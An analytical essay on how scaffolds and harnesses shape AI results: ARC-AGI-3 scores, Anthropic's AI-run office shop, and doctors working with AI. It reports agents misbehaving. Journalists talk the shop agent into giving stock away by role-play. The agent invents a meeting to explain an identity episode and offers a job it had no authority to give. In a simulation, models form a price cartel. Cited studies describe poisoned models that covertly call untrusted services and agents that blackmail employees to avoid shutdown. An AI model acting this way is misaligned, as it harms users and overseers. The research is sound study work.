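The strangest result is that, in the Standard harness, Astra scored only half as much at low reasoning effort as at none. This may be chance, since ARC Prize reports a single run for each setting. Or, with private reasoning switched off, Astra may have reasoned more in its visible replies, which the Standard harness keeps. At low effort, some of that reasoning would have been private, and so lost after each turn.

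If "none" in the top row means what it appears to mean, the adapter had little private reasoning to preserve, yet the score was still 61.5 points higher. In that case, compaction or some other difference between the harnesses must have caused most of the increase. A run with only one of the two features switched on would help settle this.

### Dividing the credit

Astra scores 35.2% with the Standard harness and no reasoning effort, and 98.6% with the adapter and maximum effort. How much of this 63.4-point gain is due to the harness, and how much to the effort?

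| | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gain from the adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effort | 35.2 | 96.7 | 61.5 |
| Maximum effort | 62.7 | 98.6 | 35.9 |
| Gain from effort | 27.5 | 1.9 | |

Raising the effort and switching to the adapter add 63.4 points together, but how much each adds depends on which we change first. If we raise the effort first, it adds 27.5 points, and the adapter then adds 35.9. If we switch to the adapter first, it adds 61.5, and raising the effort then adds only 1.9.

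The removal test has the same problem. From the best of the four combinations, removing the adapter lowers the score by 35.9 points and removing the extra effort lowers it by 1.9. These losses total 37.8 points, which leaves 25.6 attributed to neither. This happens because the two can partly replace each other. A model needs less reasoning at each turn if it retains what it has learned, and more reasoning can partly make up for what it has forgotten.

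One way to divide the whole gain is to average over the two orders:

effort: (27.5 + 1.9) ÷ 2 = 14.7 points

harness: (61.5 + 35.9) ÷ 2 = 48.7 points

This average is called the *Shapley value*, and economists use it to divide the proceeds of a joint project. Its advantages are that the shares add up to the total and don't depend on which factor is counted first. In effect, it credits each factor with half of the 25.6 points that either could have supplied.

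But splitting those points equally is a convention, so the runs don't show that 12.8 of them "really" came from the harness. Anyone making a decision will usually have a more specific question, and can answer it with one of the original differences. A developer who already uses the adapter and is deciding whether to pay for more reasoning should look at the 1.9-point gain, because the average of 14.7 would mislead her. Someone who can't use the adapter should expect more reasoning to add 27.5 points.

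The shares also depend on the effort level we start from. If we start from low effort instead of none, the total gain is 81.1 points. By the average, 22.9 of those points go to effort and 58.2 to the harness. Effort's share rises from 23% to 28%, although Astra hasn't changed.

Neither share measures what the model itself contributed, because all four runs used the same weights. Measuring that would require changing the model. In the Standard harness, going from Sol to Astra raised the official score from 7.8% to 62.7%, a gain of 54.9 points. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, instead compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%. That comparison credits the model with all 92.1 points, even though the harness changed too. Averaging the model's contribution over both orders, changing the model first or the harness first,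 would require Sol's score with the adapter on the semi-private games. OpenAI's 38.3% can't substitute because it comes from the public games.

### A scale that stops at 100%

The 100% limit on scores makes reasoning effort look less useful in the adapter than it may be. Astra already scored 96.7% there with no reasoning effort, so more reasoning could have added at most 3.3 points.

We can allow for this by measuring the share of the remaining shortfall that each change removed. Maximum effort reduced the shortfall from 64.8 points to 37.3 in the Standard harness, or by 42%, and from 3.3 to 1.4 in the adapter, or by 58%. By this measure, effort helped at least as much in the adapter. Switching from the Standard harness to the adapter removed about 95% of the shortfall without reasoning effort and 96% with maximum effort. The two factors therefore seem to work almost independently, although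 they seemed to substitute for each other when we measured their effects in points.

We shouldn't make much of the 58%, because it depends on a difference of 1.9 points between two single runs. The adapter scores vary between 98.0% and 99.9% across effort levels from low to maximum, in no clear order. But the comparison shows that the 25.6-point overlap is partly due to the scale.

The ceiling also hides differences in skill. In the adapter at maximum effort, Astra took on average 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline. A model that took 13% fewer on every level would reach the limit of 1.15, and one that matched people on every level would also score 100%. The score of 99.9% at high effort implies that Astra finished every level of every game. An average loss of 0.1 points over 55 games adds up to 5.5 points in total, while failing the last of five levels would lower a single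 game's score by 33.

By November 2026 several models had reached or nearly reached this ceiling. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The differences are too small to rank these models confidently, but the games still separate them from weaker ones, such as Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.82%. The list has only one ARC-AGI-3 score per model, so it doesn't show how much any of them gains from its harness.

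### The same test for everyone, or each model as people use it

ARC Prize wants comparable scores, so the Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface. ARC Prize also believes that a future AI with human-level general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions.

When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, it rejected harnesses for official results. Its main evidence came from researchers who had built harnesses while looking at three of the public games. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game. On another game, the model scored 0.0% with or without the harness. In its paper, the foundation concluded that scores with such harnesses measure the ingenuity of the people who build them, and that the harnesses' strategies don't carry over to unfamiliar games.

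That is a good argument against strategies written for particular games, but it hardly applies to the Provider Adapter, because preserving a model's reasoning gives it no information about how to play. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, drew this distinction in a reply to OpenAI in July. According to The Decoder, he ruled out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings available to every customer, if testers report the settings and the cost. He also admitted that this creates "a potential parity issue", since companies offer different settings.

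OpenAI argues that a test should run a model the way its developers and customers do. It trains its models to reason privately and to keep that reasoning, and it deploys them this way in ChatGPT and Codex. On this view, discarding the reasoning after every move tests the model under conditions it wasn't designed for. OpenAI adds that benchmarks usually measure the harness, the prompt and the settings along with the model.

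Using the same interface for every model doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. If one model relies on private reasoning and another writes most of its thinking in its replies, a harness that discards private reasoning will hurt the first model more. The Decoder also describes a disagreement over whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older type of connection that lacked features Anthropic's connection already offered.

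The Standard harness doesn't isolate the weights. ARC Prize reaches most commercial models through an *API*, the connection a company provides for other people's software, and the paper concedes that a model may be using its own tools on the company's side. It also predicts that the best ideas from harnesses will move to the company's side, as chain-of-thought prompting did when it went from outside software that got a model to reason in steps to part of OpenAI's o1. The testers would count compaction as part of the model if a company did all of it on its own servers without telling anyone, but as part of the harness if the customer had to switch it on, even though the computation would be the same.

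TNW notes that the adapter uses documented features that any developer can call, so a customer can buy almost exactly the system that scored 99.9%. TNW therefore draws too sharp a contrast when it sums up the dispute by saying that an assembled system got that score while OpenAI sells a model.

OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in the higher number, claims in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, reports that a draft sent to journalists had given 98.6%. Both numbers are in ARC Prize's table, for maximum and high effort, so OpenAI may simply have moved from one row to the other. A disclaimer in the announcement says that scores are the maximum at any effort level. Choosing the best of several runs tends to favour lucky ones, but it makes little difference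 here because all six adapter runs scored above 96%.

The Standard score is better for comparing models from several companies with the same minimal support, while the adapter score is better for estimating what Astra can do for someone who uses it as OpenAI intends. The adapter score is also more useful to anyone worried about what a model might be able to do if misused, because a person who wanted to misuse Astra would have no reason to switch off its memory.

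ARC Prize now reports both results under separate labels. It does not regard even a score of 99.9% as proof of human-level general intelligence, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world.

### The testers who had no scratch pad

ARC Prize says it tries to give people and AI systems the same testing procedure. It recruited about 500 members of the public, who played in person without a scratch pad or a tool for running code. A third harness, PRO-LONG, let Astra write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find its way, another to handle combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize says readers should treat the PRO-LONG results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

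By the same reasoning, the notes in the Standard harness are a scratch pad, which the human testers didn't have. But the testers could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. In the Standard harness, Astra is more like Otto with his notebook, who keeps only what he has written down.

The adapter restores something like the memory the testers had, which brings Astra's test closer to the human one in this respect, although the software can preserve far more detail than a person playing a new game can remember. Neither harness gives Astra the same conditions as a human tester, and no other design could match them exactly, because nobody can erase a person's memory of the last move or give a language model ordinary human memory.

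A score of 100% is well above what a person would ordinarily get on a first attempt. ARC Prize says that people can solve all the games, by which it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed that level, so it leaves out everyone who got stuck. OpenAI estimates from the published records of play that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

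The baseline has also changed. At the launch in March 2026, it was the second-best of ten players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The April version of the paper uses the median instead, which is easier for a model to match.

### Components that help and components that interfere

Scaffolds also affect results in more ordinary work than ARC-AGI-3. In *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) compared the source code of 13 programming agents and found seven ways of shortening a long history. The scaffolds gave the model anywhere from zero to 37 tools. He warns that benchmark scores mix the effect of the scaffold with that of the model, and that earlier studies of agent behavior often paired different scaffolds with different models.

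Small changes to a scaffold can matter. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCreate*, define an agent as a model together with its scaffold, and use one AI system to improve another's scaffold. In one example, agents fixing bugs in real software projects often recorded their changes in the project's history before submitting them, which left the submitted file empty. Adding a check just before submission raised the share of tasks they passed by more than 2%. In another example, a model could test a statistical prediction on fresh data but didn't do so reliably until its scaffold included an instruction to do so.

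However, adding more scaffolding can lower a model's score. In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested all 32 combinations, including none, of five common components: instructions to plan, tools, a working memory, instructions to reason step by step, and prompts to review the work so far. On questions that require several facts, a small Llama model scored 0.233 out of 1 with tools alone and 0.177 with all five. On arithmetic problems, the best combination had three components and got 43% right, compared with 24% for all five and 22% for tools alone.

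Liu divides the credit as we did for Astra, but with five components, which can be added in 120 orders. On the factual questions, tools contribute 0.177 on average and planning contributes −0.029. Liu reports that tools account for 70% of the scaffold's value, but this figure counts the losses from planning and memory as positive amounts in the total. If we subtract them instead, the five contributions add up to 0.164, and tools account for 108% of the improvement. Both percentages are arithmetically correct, which is another reason to be cautious about claims of how much one part contributes to a result.

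In Liu's experiments, the choice of components mattered less for stronger models. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the combinations tested all scored between 0.395 and 0.398 on the factual questions. Astra is far stronger than any of the models in those experiments, yet it still gained at least 35.9 points from its harness at every level of effort. Task length probably explains the difference. Liu's agents had at most four steps in which to answer, so they had little to forget, while one of the notes that ARC Prize quotes from Astra comes from frame 708 of a game.

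## A shop run by a language model: where the goal of a scaffolded agent sits

In ARC-AGI-3 the goal is to win the game, so the dispute over Astra's scores is only about capability. The goal is harder to identify in a shop that Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems for safety, set up in 2025. They put a Claude model in charge and told it to make a profit, but it sold metal cubes for less than they had cost and gave some stock away. The model might have been pursuing profit badly or pursuing something else fairly well.

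### The first month

The first report, Anthropic's *Project Vend*, describes a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout in the company's San Francisco office. According to Vedomosti's *Нейросеть за прилавком* (2026), this phase ran from 13 March to 17 April 2025. The shopkeeper, which Anthropic nicknamed Claudius, was Claude Sonnet 3.7 in a scaffold. Its prompt included the sentence "Your task is to generate profits from it by stocking it with popular products" and a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

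Claudius could search the web, set the checkout prices and talk on Slack to customers, who were Anthropic employees. It kept notes on things like the shop's balance, because the full history would not fit in its context window. It used an email tool to order stock and ask for physical help, but the tool didn't send real emails. Andon's staff restocked the shelves and also played the wholesaler, without revealing this to Claudius.

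Claudius was good at finding suppliers of unusual goods and refused requests for dangerous ones, but the shop lost money. Anthropic shows the loss only in a chart, while AI Central's newsletter post *AI Runs the Store* says the shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to just under $800. The steepest drop came from the metal cubes, which became a craze after an employee asked for a tungsten one as a joke.

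Customers also talked Claudius into giving them discount codes. When one of them questioned a 25% discount for Anthropic employees, who made up about 99% of the customers, Claudius called this an excellent point and announced a plan to abolish the codes. Within days it was offering them again.

Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests. This would explain the discounts, but not everything else that went wrong. One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online, and Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. An agent trying to make a profit would have accepted, and so would one trying to please people. Some of its failures were just bad management and aren't evidence of its goal.

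### A better model or a better-run shop

The second phase went better. The report on it, also called *Project Vend* (Anthropic, 2025), came out in December of that year and describes changes to nearly every part of the system:

| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.0, later 4.5 |
| Instructions | Make a profit | Revised; check prices and delivery times before answering a request |
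| Records | Notes | Also a customer database, and an inventory showing what each item cost |
| Web | Search | Better search, and a browser for comparing suppliers |
| Other agents | None | Seymour Cash, the "CEO"; Clothius, which designed merchandise |
| Sites | San Francisco | San Francisco (two machines), New York, London |

People still delivered the goods and stacked the shelves, and Claudius had to check with a person before buying anything. Staff also stepped in when Claudius made mistakes. It offered someone a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage, and an employee had to point out that it had no authority to hire. It was also about to agree to a set price for onions to be bought months later, a kind of contract that US law has banned since 1958.

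Anthropic again gives the profits only in charts, which show that loss-making weeks became rare. In one message, Seymour Cash praises a day's revenue of $408.75 and reports $2,649.20 so far towards a target of $15,000. It then gives the remaining gap as $12,287.25, although the correct figure is $12,350.80.

Anthropic added an AI CEO, Seymour Cash, partly to curb Claudius's generosity. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Seymour Cash ran on the same model as Claudius, and it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic thinks the business may have started to make money in spite of Seymour Cash.

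We can't tell from this design whether the better results came from the model or from everything around it. Anthropic kept changing the setup and says there was no clean break between the phases. Customers' behavior also changed, because employees grew tired of pressing for deals. Separating the two causes would require at least the four combinations we had for Astra, with the old and new models each run with the old and new tools. Anthropic considers the rule about checking prices and delivery times one of its most effective changes. That is plausible, since quoting a price before looking up the cost is an easy way to lose money, but Anthropic reports no run of the new models without the rule.

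In November 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs tried both setups in the newsroom of *The Wall Street Journal*. This made the customers more comparable, but the model and the tools still changed together. The reporter who stocked the shelves describes the trial in Globes' *זה מה שקרה כשסוכן AI מונה לנהל את מכונת החטיפים במשרד*. Claudius started with $1,000, was eventually allowed to make single purchases of up to $80 without asking, and lost more than $1,000 in three weeks.

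Anthropic's reports cover only these two phases, both in 2025. A Fortune story that appears on Qoshe as *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026) says the office shop was doing so well after six months that it had become "a bit boring". By April 2026 Andon Labs had opened a full-sized shop in San Francisco, Andon Market. An agent called Luna runs it, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a Google Gemini model, according to *Anthropic's Three Experiments Letting Claude Do Business* (2026).

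Luna received $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of turning a profit. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna made mistakes with staff schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders. Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. Luna hired two full-time workers, but Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs is their formal employer and guarantees their pay.

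### Several ways to move the target

The prompt is the obvious first place to apply the retargeting test. Nobody ran the office shop with a different aim, but if Andon Labs had replaced "generate profits" with an instruction to sell the staff food at cost, Claudius would presumably have set its prices accordingly.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a separate experiment in which Claude agents traded goods, contains a real example. An employee had told one agent that it could buy itself a gift for under $5, and the agent offered $3 for nineteen ping-pong balls. That single instruction gave the agent a goal it probably would not have had otherwise.

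But the prompt can't be the only place where the goal sits, because Claudius gave away crisps while the instruction to make a profit was still in its prompt. If Anthropic's explanation is right, training had left a competing aim in the weights.

Project Vend doesn't test this directly, because replacing Sonnet 3.7 with a later model is not a small change, and the later models were also more capable. Anthropic suggested training a model with rewards for sound business decisions, but didn't do so for the second phase. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) cites an experiment that provides better evidence. Yang and colleagues added a few poisoned examples to a model's training, and agents built on the model then reliably and covertly did things their users hadn't asked for, such as calling an untrusted outside service that could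 steal data.

In Vending-Bench, Andon's simulation of a vending business, newer models also behave quite differently from Claudius. Сизов (2026), in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, describes a run in which several models sold water on the same imaginary street. GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15 a bottle and then charged $2.14 itself. Claude Opus 5 lost all its water sales overnight but declined to report Sol. When Opus matched the lower price, Sol asked the management to punish Opus.

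The models had the same mission, so their weights may explain why they pursued it differently, though a single run could also reflect chance. Comparing either model with Claudius is riskier. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, about an earlier round, says in its full headline that the models were told to do this "at all costs". Claudius had no such instruction, so the wording of the prompt may account for some of the ruthlessness.

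The recorded cost of a cube is like the museum's address in Otto's notebook. If someone enters a figure that is too low, Claudius may sell the cube at a loss while still trying to make a profit. Its cube sales in the first phase are therefore weak evidence that it had another goal, because it often quoted prices without looking up the cost. A note saying that all stock is free this week would be more like Otto's errand page, because Claudius might follow it without any sign that something was wrong.

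A false note may have helped Claudius return to running the shop after it began acting as if it were a person. On 31 March 2025, it referred to a conversation with an Andon employee who didn't exist. The next morning, it promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Its notes then described a meeting in which Anthropic's security team told it that someone had modified it to believe it was a person, as an April Fool's joke. No such meeting took place, but Claudius gave this explanation to the staff and went back to running the shop. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode or how Claudius recovered, so we can't be sure that the note helped.

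Customers could change the agent's goal without changing any part of the system. In the newsroom, Claudius at first kept strictly to its rules, while only a handful of staff could message it. Then the newspaper gave nearly 70 journalists access. One of them, Katherine Long, sent more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, in a basement at Moscow State University. Claudius announced that everything would be free. Globes says this happened to the first version of Claudius, still running on Sonnet 3.7, so the conversation seems to have caused the change.

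Some of the journalists' tricks only misinformed Claudius. They got a PlayStation 5 by convincing it that it needed one for marketing, so it was still seeking profit, though badly. The Soviet story came closer to giving Claudius a new goal, since nothing in it suggested that free snacks would be profitable. Within days Claudius had given away nearly all its stock. It's hard to say whether it was as good at pursuing this target as the old one, because giving things away is much easier than selling them at a profit.

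The people who stacked the shelves are more like the working woman's liver. The shop needed them, but its aim would have been the same if they had put the crisps on a different shelf. The colleagues who oversaw the project had much more control. When employees convinced Claudius that one of them, Mihir, had won an election for CEO, the overseers took the job back and gave it to Seymour Cash.

The prompt, the weights, the notes and the customers can each change the agent's goal, but some changes spread further than others. A customer can redirect one shop until somebody notices. A change to the prompt affects every conversation the shop has, and a change to the weights affects every product that uses the model. Claudius and its CEO, Seymour Cash, had different roles but the same weights, which may be why Seymour Cash was so lenient too.

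The best place to correct a goal isn't always where it came from. Anthropic attributes the model's eagerness to please to training, but reduced the discounts with firmer prompts, which are much easier to change than the weights.

### From a model's answers to an agent's conduct

Training may be able to give a model an aim that lasts inside a scaffold, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue against relying on questions to the model alone to discover an agent's goals. They examine questionnaire-style tests, which describe a situation in a few lines and ask a model what it would do. In one example, the model is babysitting and must choose between keeping the child safe and exposing the child to something potentially lethal. Predicting an agent's behavior from the answer assumes that the model's responses carry over to what it does in real situations with a scaffold, an assumption they call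 *scaffold-generalization*.

They identify four differences that could make this assumption fail:

- A questionnaire picks out the facts that matter, while an agent has to find them in a stream of material. In their illustration, the news that a company will replace a model tomorrow is in an email surrounded by lunch plans and a fire safety policy.
- The model usually chooses from a few listed answers, but an agent can combine many tool calls, each of which may look harmless.
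- The questionnaire ends after one reply. An agent sees the results of what it does and adjusts over many steps.
- A scaffold changes how the model processes information, by prompting it to plan and reason and by giving it a memory, so earlier events affect later decisions.

Part of their evidence is about capability. For example, one scaffold raised a model's success rate at a number puzzle from about 7% to as much as 74%. Like Astra's scores, this result doesn't show that scaffolds change what a system tends to do when it has a choice.

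Comparisons of the same model with and without a scaffold are more relevant. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that models which usually refuse harmful requests in a chat often carry them out as agents, even without a special prompt to get around their training. Kumar and colleagues found something similar for agents that operate a web browser. In a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, standard training on human ratings made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not when it acted as an agent.

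The paper also cites a study by Lynch and colleagues in which agents blackmailed company employees in up to 96% of cases to avoid being shut down. That is alarming, but showing a gap between answers and conduct would also require the same models' answers to a questionnaire.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their case preliminary. They say that whether scaffold-generalization holds is still an open empirical question, and that it is unclear how much models and agents generally differ in alignment. They recommend testing agents in realistic situations and checking whether each test catches systems that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave. Testing one agent would still not be enough, because other companies can put the same model into scaffolds that its developer has never seen.

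Claudius offers some evidence both for and against scaffold-generalization. When an employee questioned its discounts, it gave the right answer, then did the opposite within days. The answer came from an agent rather than a bare model, so this isn't a direct test, but it does show that a sensible reply can reveal little about later conduct. But if Claudius's eagerness to please came from training a chat assistant, that tendency did carry over to running a shop, so a broad tendency may survive the move into a scaffold better than a particular answer does.

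Realistic scaffolds don't remove the need to test in the real world. According to Vedomosti, a simulated vending business gave encouraging results in February 2025, shortly before the real shop lost money.

### What has the goal?

David Chalmers, who co-wrote the original argument about Otto, has since described what we talk to when we talk to a language model as a quasi-agent with *quasi-beliefs* and *quasi-desires* (talk abstract, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Simons Foundation). The prefix lets us describe a system's behavior in terms of beliefs and desires while leaving open whether they are genuine.

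In *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Congdon (2025) lists four candidates for what has these states: the model itself, the hardware that runs it, a virtual instance of the model, and a *thread*, which links the successive pieces of hardware that handle a conversation. Chalmers favours a virtual entity tied to the conversation's thread of memory. He compares it to an online shopping cart, whose contents many computers may store and process while the customer deals with one cart throughout.

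This fits a private chat better than it fits Claudius, which dealt with many customers and had no single conversation. If each conversation was a separate thread, Long and the customer who wanted Irn-Bru were dealing with different quasi-agents, neither of which ran the shop. If the thread was the shop's notes and records, there was one quasi-agent, and it could have survived the change from Sonnet 4.0 to Sonnet 4.5. The second reading is more useful for explaining why the shop lost money, since the losses built up across conversations.

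Keeling and Street (2026) offer a rival view that gives the user a larger part. In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, they argue that the character a person talks to emerges between the user and the model as each predicts what the other will do, rather than existing inside the model. This is why the character could persist even if several models took turns producing its replies. They borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's standard that a system has mental states if attributing them allows efficient, accurate and robust predictions that lower-level descriptions can't match.

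Keeling and Street compare a conversation with a language model to a game of Dungeons and Dragons in which two people play a queen and a bard. The queen and the bard don't have minds of their own, because the players' minds explain what the characters say and do more simply. Keeling and Street think no similar explanation of the conversation with a language model works as well as treating the character as having a mind. They present this view as plausible rather than proven, and they don't try to show that Dennett's standard is right.

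The Soviet vending machine is a good example for them. Long needed more than 140 messages to bring it about, and we couldn't have predicted the free snacks from the model or its prompt alone. But Claudius gave discounts to many customers, and Seymour Cash, which dealt mainly with Claudius rather than with customers, was nearly as indulgent. Knowing how Anthropic trained the model would help more in predicting the next discount than knowing who was asking.

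## Doctors and chess players with AI: what the person adds to the team

In a *human-AI team*, a person and an AI system produce one decision or product together. They normally work towards the same result, such as a won game or a correct diagnosis, whereas some of Claudius's customers wanted free snacks from a shop that aimed to make a profit. The main question is then whether the team performs better than its stronger member would alone.

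### Amateurs with three computers

In the 2000s, chess players competed in *freestyle* tournaments, where they could take help from anyone or anything, including grandmasters, databases and engines (programs that analyse a position and suggest moves). ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that two amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, used three computers to win an online tournament, beating teams of strong grandmasters. The US Chess Federation rated the two amateurs at 1685 and 1398, while grandmasters are usually rated around 2500 or more.

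Some of the other results suggest that a person with a machine beats a machine alone. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reports that both entries from Hydra, a chess computer with special hardware and up to 32 processors, went out early. According to a forum post, *Freestyle chess tournament*, so did every other team that ran engines without strong human help.

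But nobody entered the winners' three computers on their own, so we don't know how much the winners themselves added. According to the forum post, they ran four different engines, so they may have added a good deal by choosing among the engines' suggestions. Or they may just have had better equipment, as a reply to the post suggests.

Later tournaments gave mixed results. A team using Hydra's hardware won the second. Nickel reports in *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* that a 32-processor machine playing on its own came first in the qualifying round of the sixth. But human-computer teams finished ahead of it in the final. Vasik Rajlich, who led the winning team, had written Rybka, the engine the machine was running.

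None of this settles whether a person still improves a top engine, because engines have become far stronger since then. A fair test would match a person and an engine against the same engine playing alone on the same hardware. Even then, if both sides played well enough to draw nearly every game, the score would show little of what the person added.

Such a test would measure the *team gain*, the team's score minus the score of its better member working alone. If a person scores 70, an AI 85 and the two together 80, the person gains 10 points from the AI, but the team gain is −5. Researchers call a person's improvement over working alone *augmentation* and a positive team gain *synergy*.

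### Fifty doctors and GPT-4

In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). They randomly assigned half the doctors to use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, along with their usual reference works and search engines. The other half had only the usual resources. The cases came from real patients but had never been published, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers in training.

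For each case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each. They then chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Graders, who didn't know where each answer came from, scored every part, so a doctor could score well for sound reasoning even with the wrong final diagnosis.

Doctors scored a median of 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the team gain was about −16 points.

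However, some of the credit for GPT-4's 92% belongs to the researchers, who had refined its prompt in advance. The doctors had to work out for themselves how to use GPT-4, and 15 of the 25 doctors in that group had used it less than once a month or never. The 92% also comes from only three runs through six cases.

Someone had also already done part of a doctor's job by questioning the patient, ordering the tests and deciding which results to include in the written cases. Removing the doctor from this team raises the score, but in a clinic GPT-4 would have no case to read without her.

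### Better workflows and a newer model

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, suspected that the doctors in that trial had gained so little because they were left to prompt the model themselves. They built a version of GPT-4 that made its own assessment, compared it with the doctor's and commented on any disagreements. Seventy doctors used it on the same kind of cases, with the same scoring. Some saw the AI's opinion first, and others gave their own answers before consulting it.

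This time the doctors did better with the AI, averaging 85% when it went first and 82% when it went second, compared with 75% with conventional resources. The AI alone scored 90% according to the abstract and 87% according to the results section. Both figures are higher than the doctors' averages with the AI, but not by enough to rule out chance.

The newest of these trials used a much stronger model and harder questions. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested 97 participants, most of them kidney specialists, on complex cases with no list of answers to choose from. An answer counted as correct if the right diagnosis was among the participant's top three. Participants in one group answered first, then saw a suggestion from GPT-5 and could revise their answers.

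| Trial | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone | Team gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% | −16 |
| Everett and colleagues, AI first | 75% | 85% | 87% or 90% | −2 or −5 |
| Everett and colleagues, AI second | 75% | 82% | 87% or 90% | −5 or −8 |
| Bentegeac and colleagues, GPT-5 | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% | −19.6 |

The last row uses a different measure from the others, so its lower scores don't mean that these doctors were worse. Their improvement may also be large partly because the comparison group had no other resources to consult.

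Other recent trials confirm that AI can help doctors, but many don't measure team gain. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors interviewed simulated patients instead of reading finished cases. They gave a correct diagnosis in 65% of consultations without AI and in 75% with it. Bentegeac and colleagues describe a trial by Qazi and colleagues in a lower-middle-income country, in which doctors who had taken a course on using AI scored 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% without one.

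In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed studies that included the AI alone. They found that doctors with AI did not consistently outperform the AI alone, and they call the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain.

### When overruling the AI pays off

To see why adding a trained doctor to an AI can lower the score, suppose a person and an AI answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The AI is right 90% of the time and the person 75%. Their errors are independent, so the person is right 75% of the time whether the AI is right or wrong.

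| | Person right | Person wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 675 | 225 |
| AI wrong | 75 | 25 |

When the two agree, the team gives their shared answer. They disagree on 300 questions, and since there are only two possible answers, exactly one of them is right each time. Let *a* be how often the person accepts the AI's answer when they disagree and the AI is right, and *b* how often she overrides it when it is wrong. The team's number of correct answers is

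675 + 225a + 75b

The AI alone gets 900. The team does better only if 75b is larger than 225(1 − a), which simplifies to

b > 3(1 − a)

For each mistake the person could correct, there are three correct answers that she could spoil. Here is how some habits work out:

| The person's habit | a | b | Team score | Team gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always accepts the AI's answer | 1 | 0 | 90% | 0 |
| Accepts 80% of the time, whether or not the AI is right | 0.8 | 0.2 | 87% | −3 |
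| Makes the right choice in 80% of disagreements | 0.8 | 0.8 | 91.5% | +1.5 |
| Keeps all her correct answers but accepts only half of the AI's | 0.5 | 1 | 86.25% | −3.75 |
| Always knows who is right | 1 | 1 | 97.5% | +7.5 |

If *a* is two-thirds or less, the team can't beat the AI even if the person catches every mistake she could. A person who can't tell the AI's good answers from its bad ones should accept them all, in which case she adds nothing.

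A better AI makes the condition stricter. If the AI is right 97% of the time and the person is still right 75% of the time, she has to accept more than about 91% of the AI's correct answers for the team to have any chance of beating the AI alone.

The condition also becomes stricter if the person and the AI tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the AI is again right 90% of the time, but the person is right on only 40 of the 100 questions it gets wrong. To keep her total at 750, she must be right on 710 of the other 900. She could then spoil 190 correct AI answers but correct only 40 mistakes, so *b* now has to exceed 4.75(1 − a).

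Shared mistakes were a risk in Everett and colleagues' trial. The researchers had told the AI to assess each case independently before considering the doctor's answers, but it didn't always do so. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*, all three of the doctor's first diagnoses appeared in the AI's output in 48% of the sampled cases when the AI went second, compared with 3% when it went first. An AI that has already seen the doctor's answer is less useful as a second opinion, so it would be safer to withhold that answer until the AI has finished its own assessment.

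Bentegeac and colleagues' trial recorded 178 occasions when a doctor's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's suggestion was right. The doctors corrected 85 of these answers, so *a* was about 0.48.

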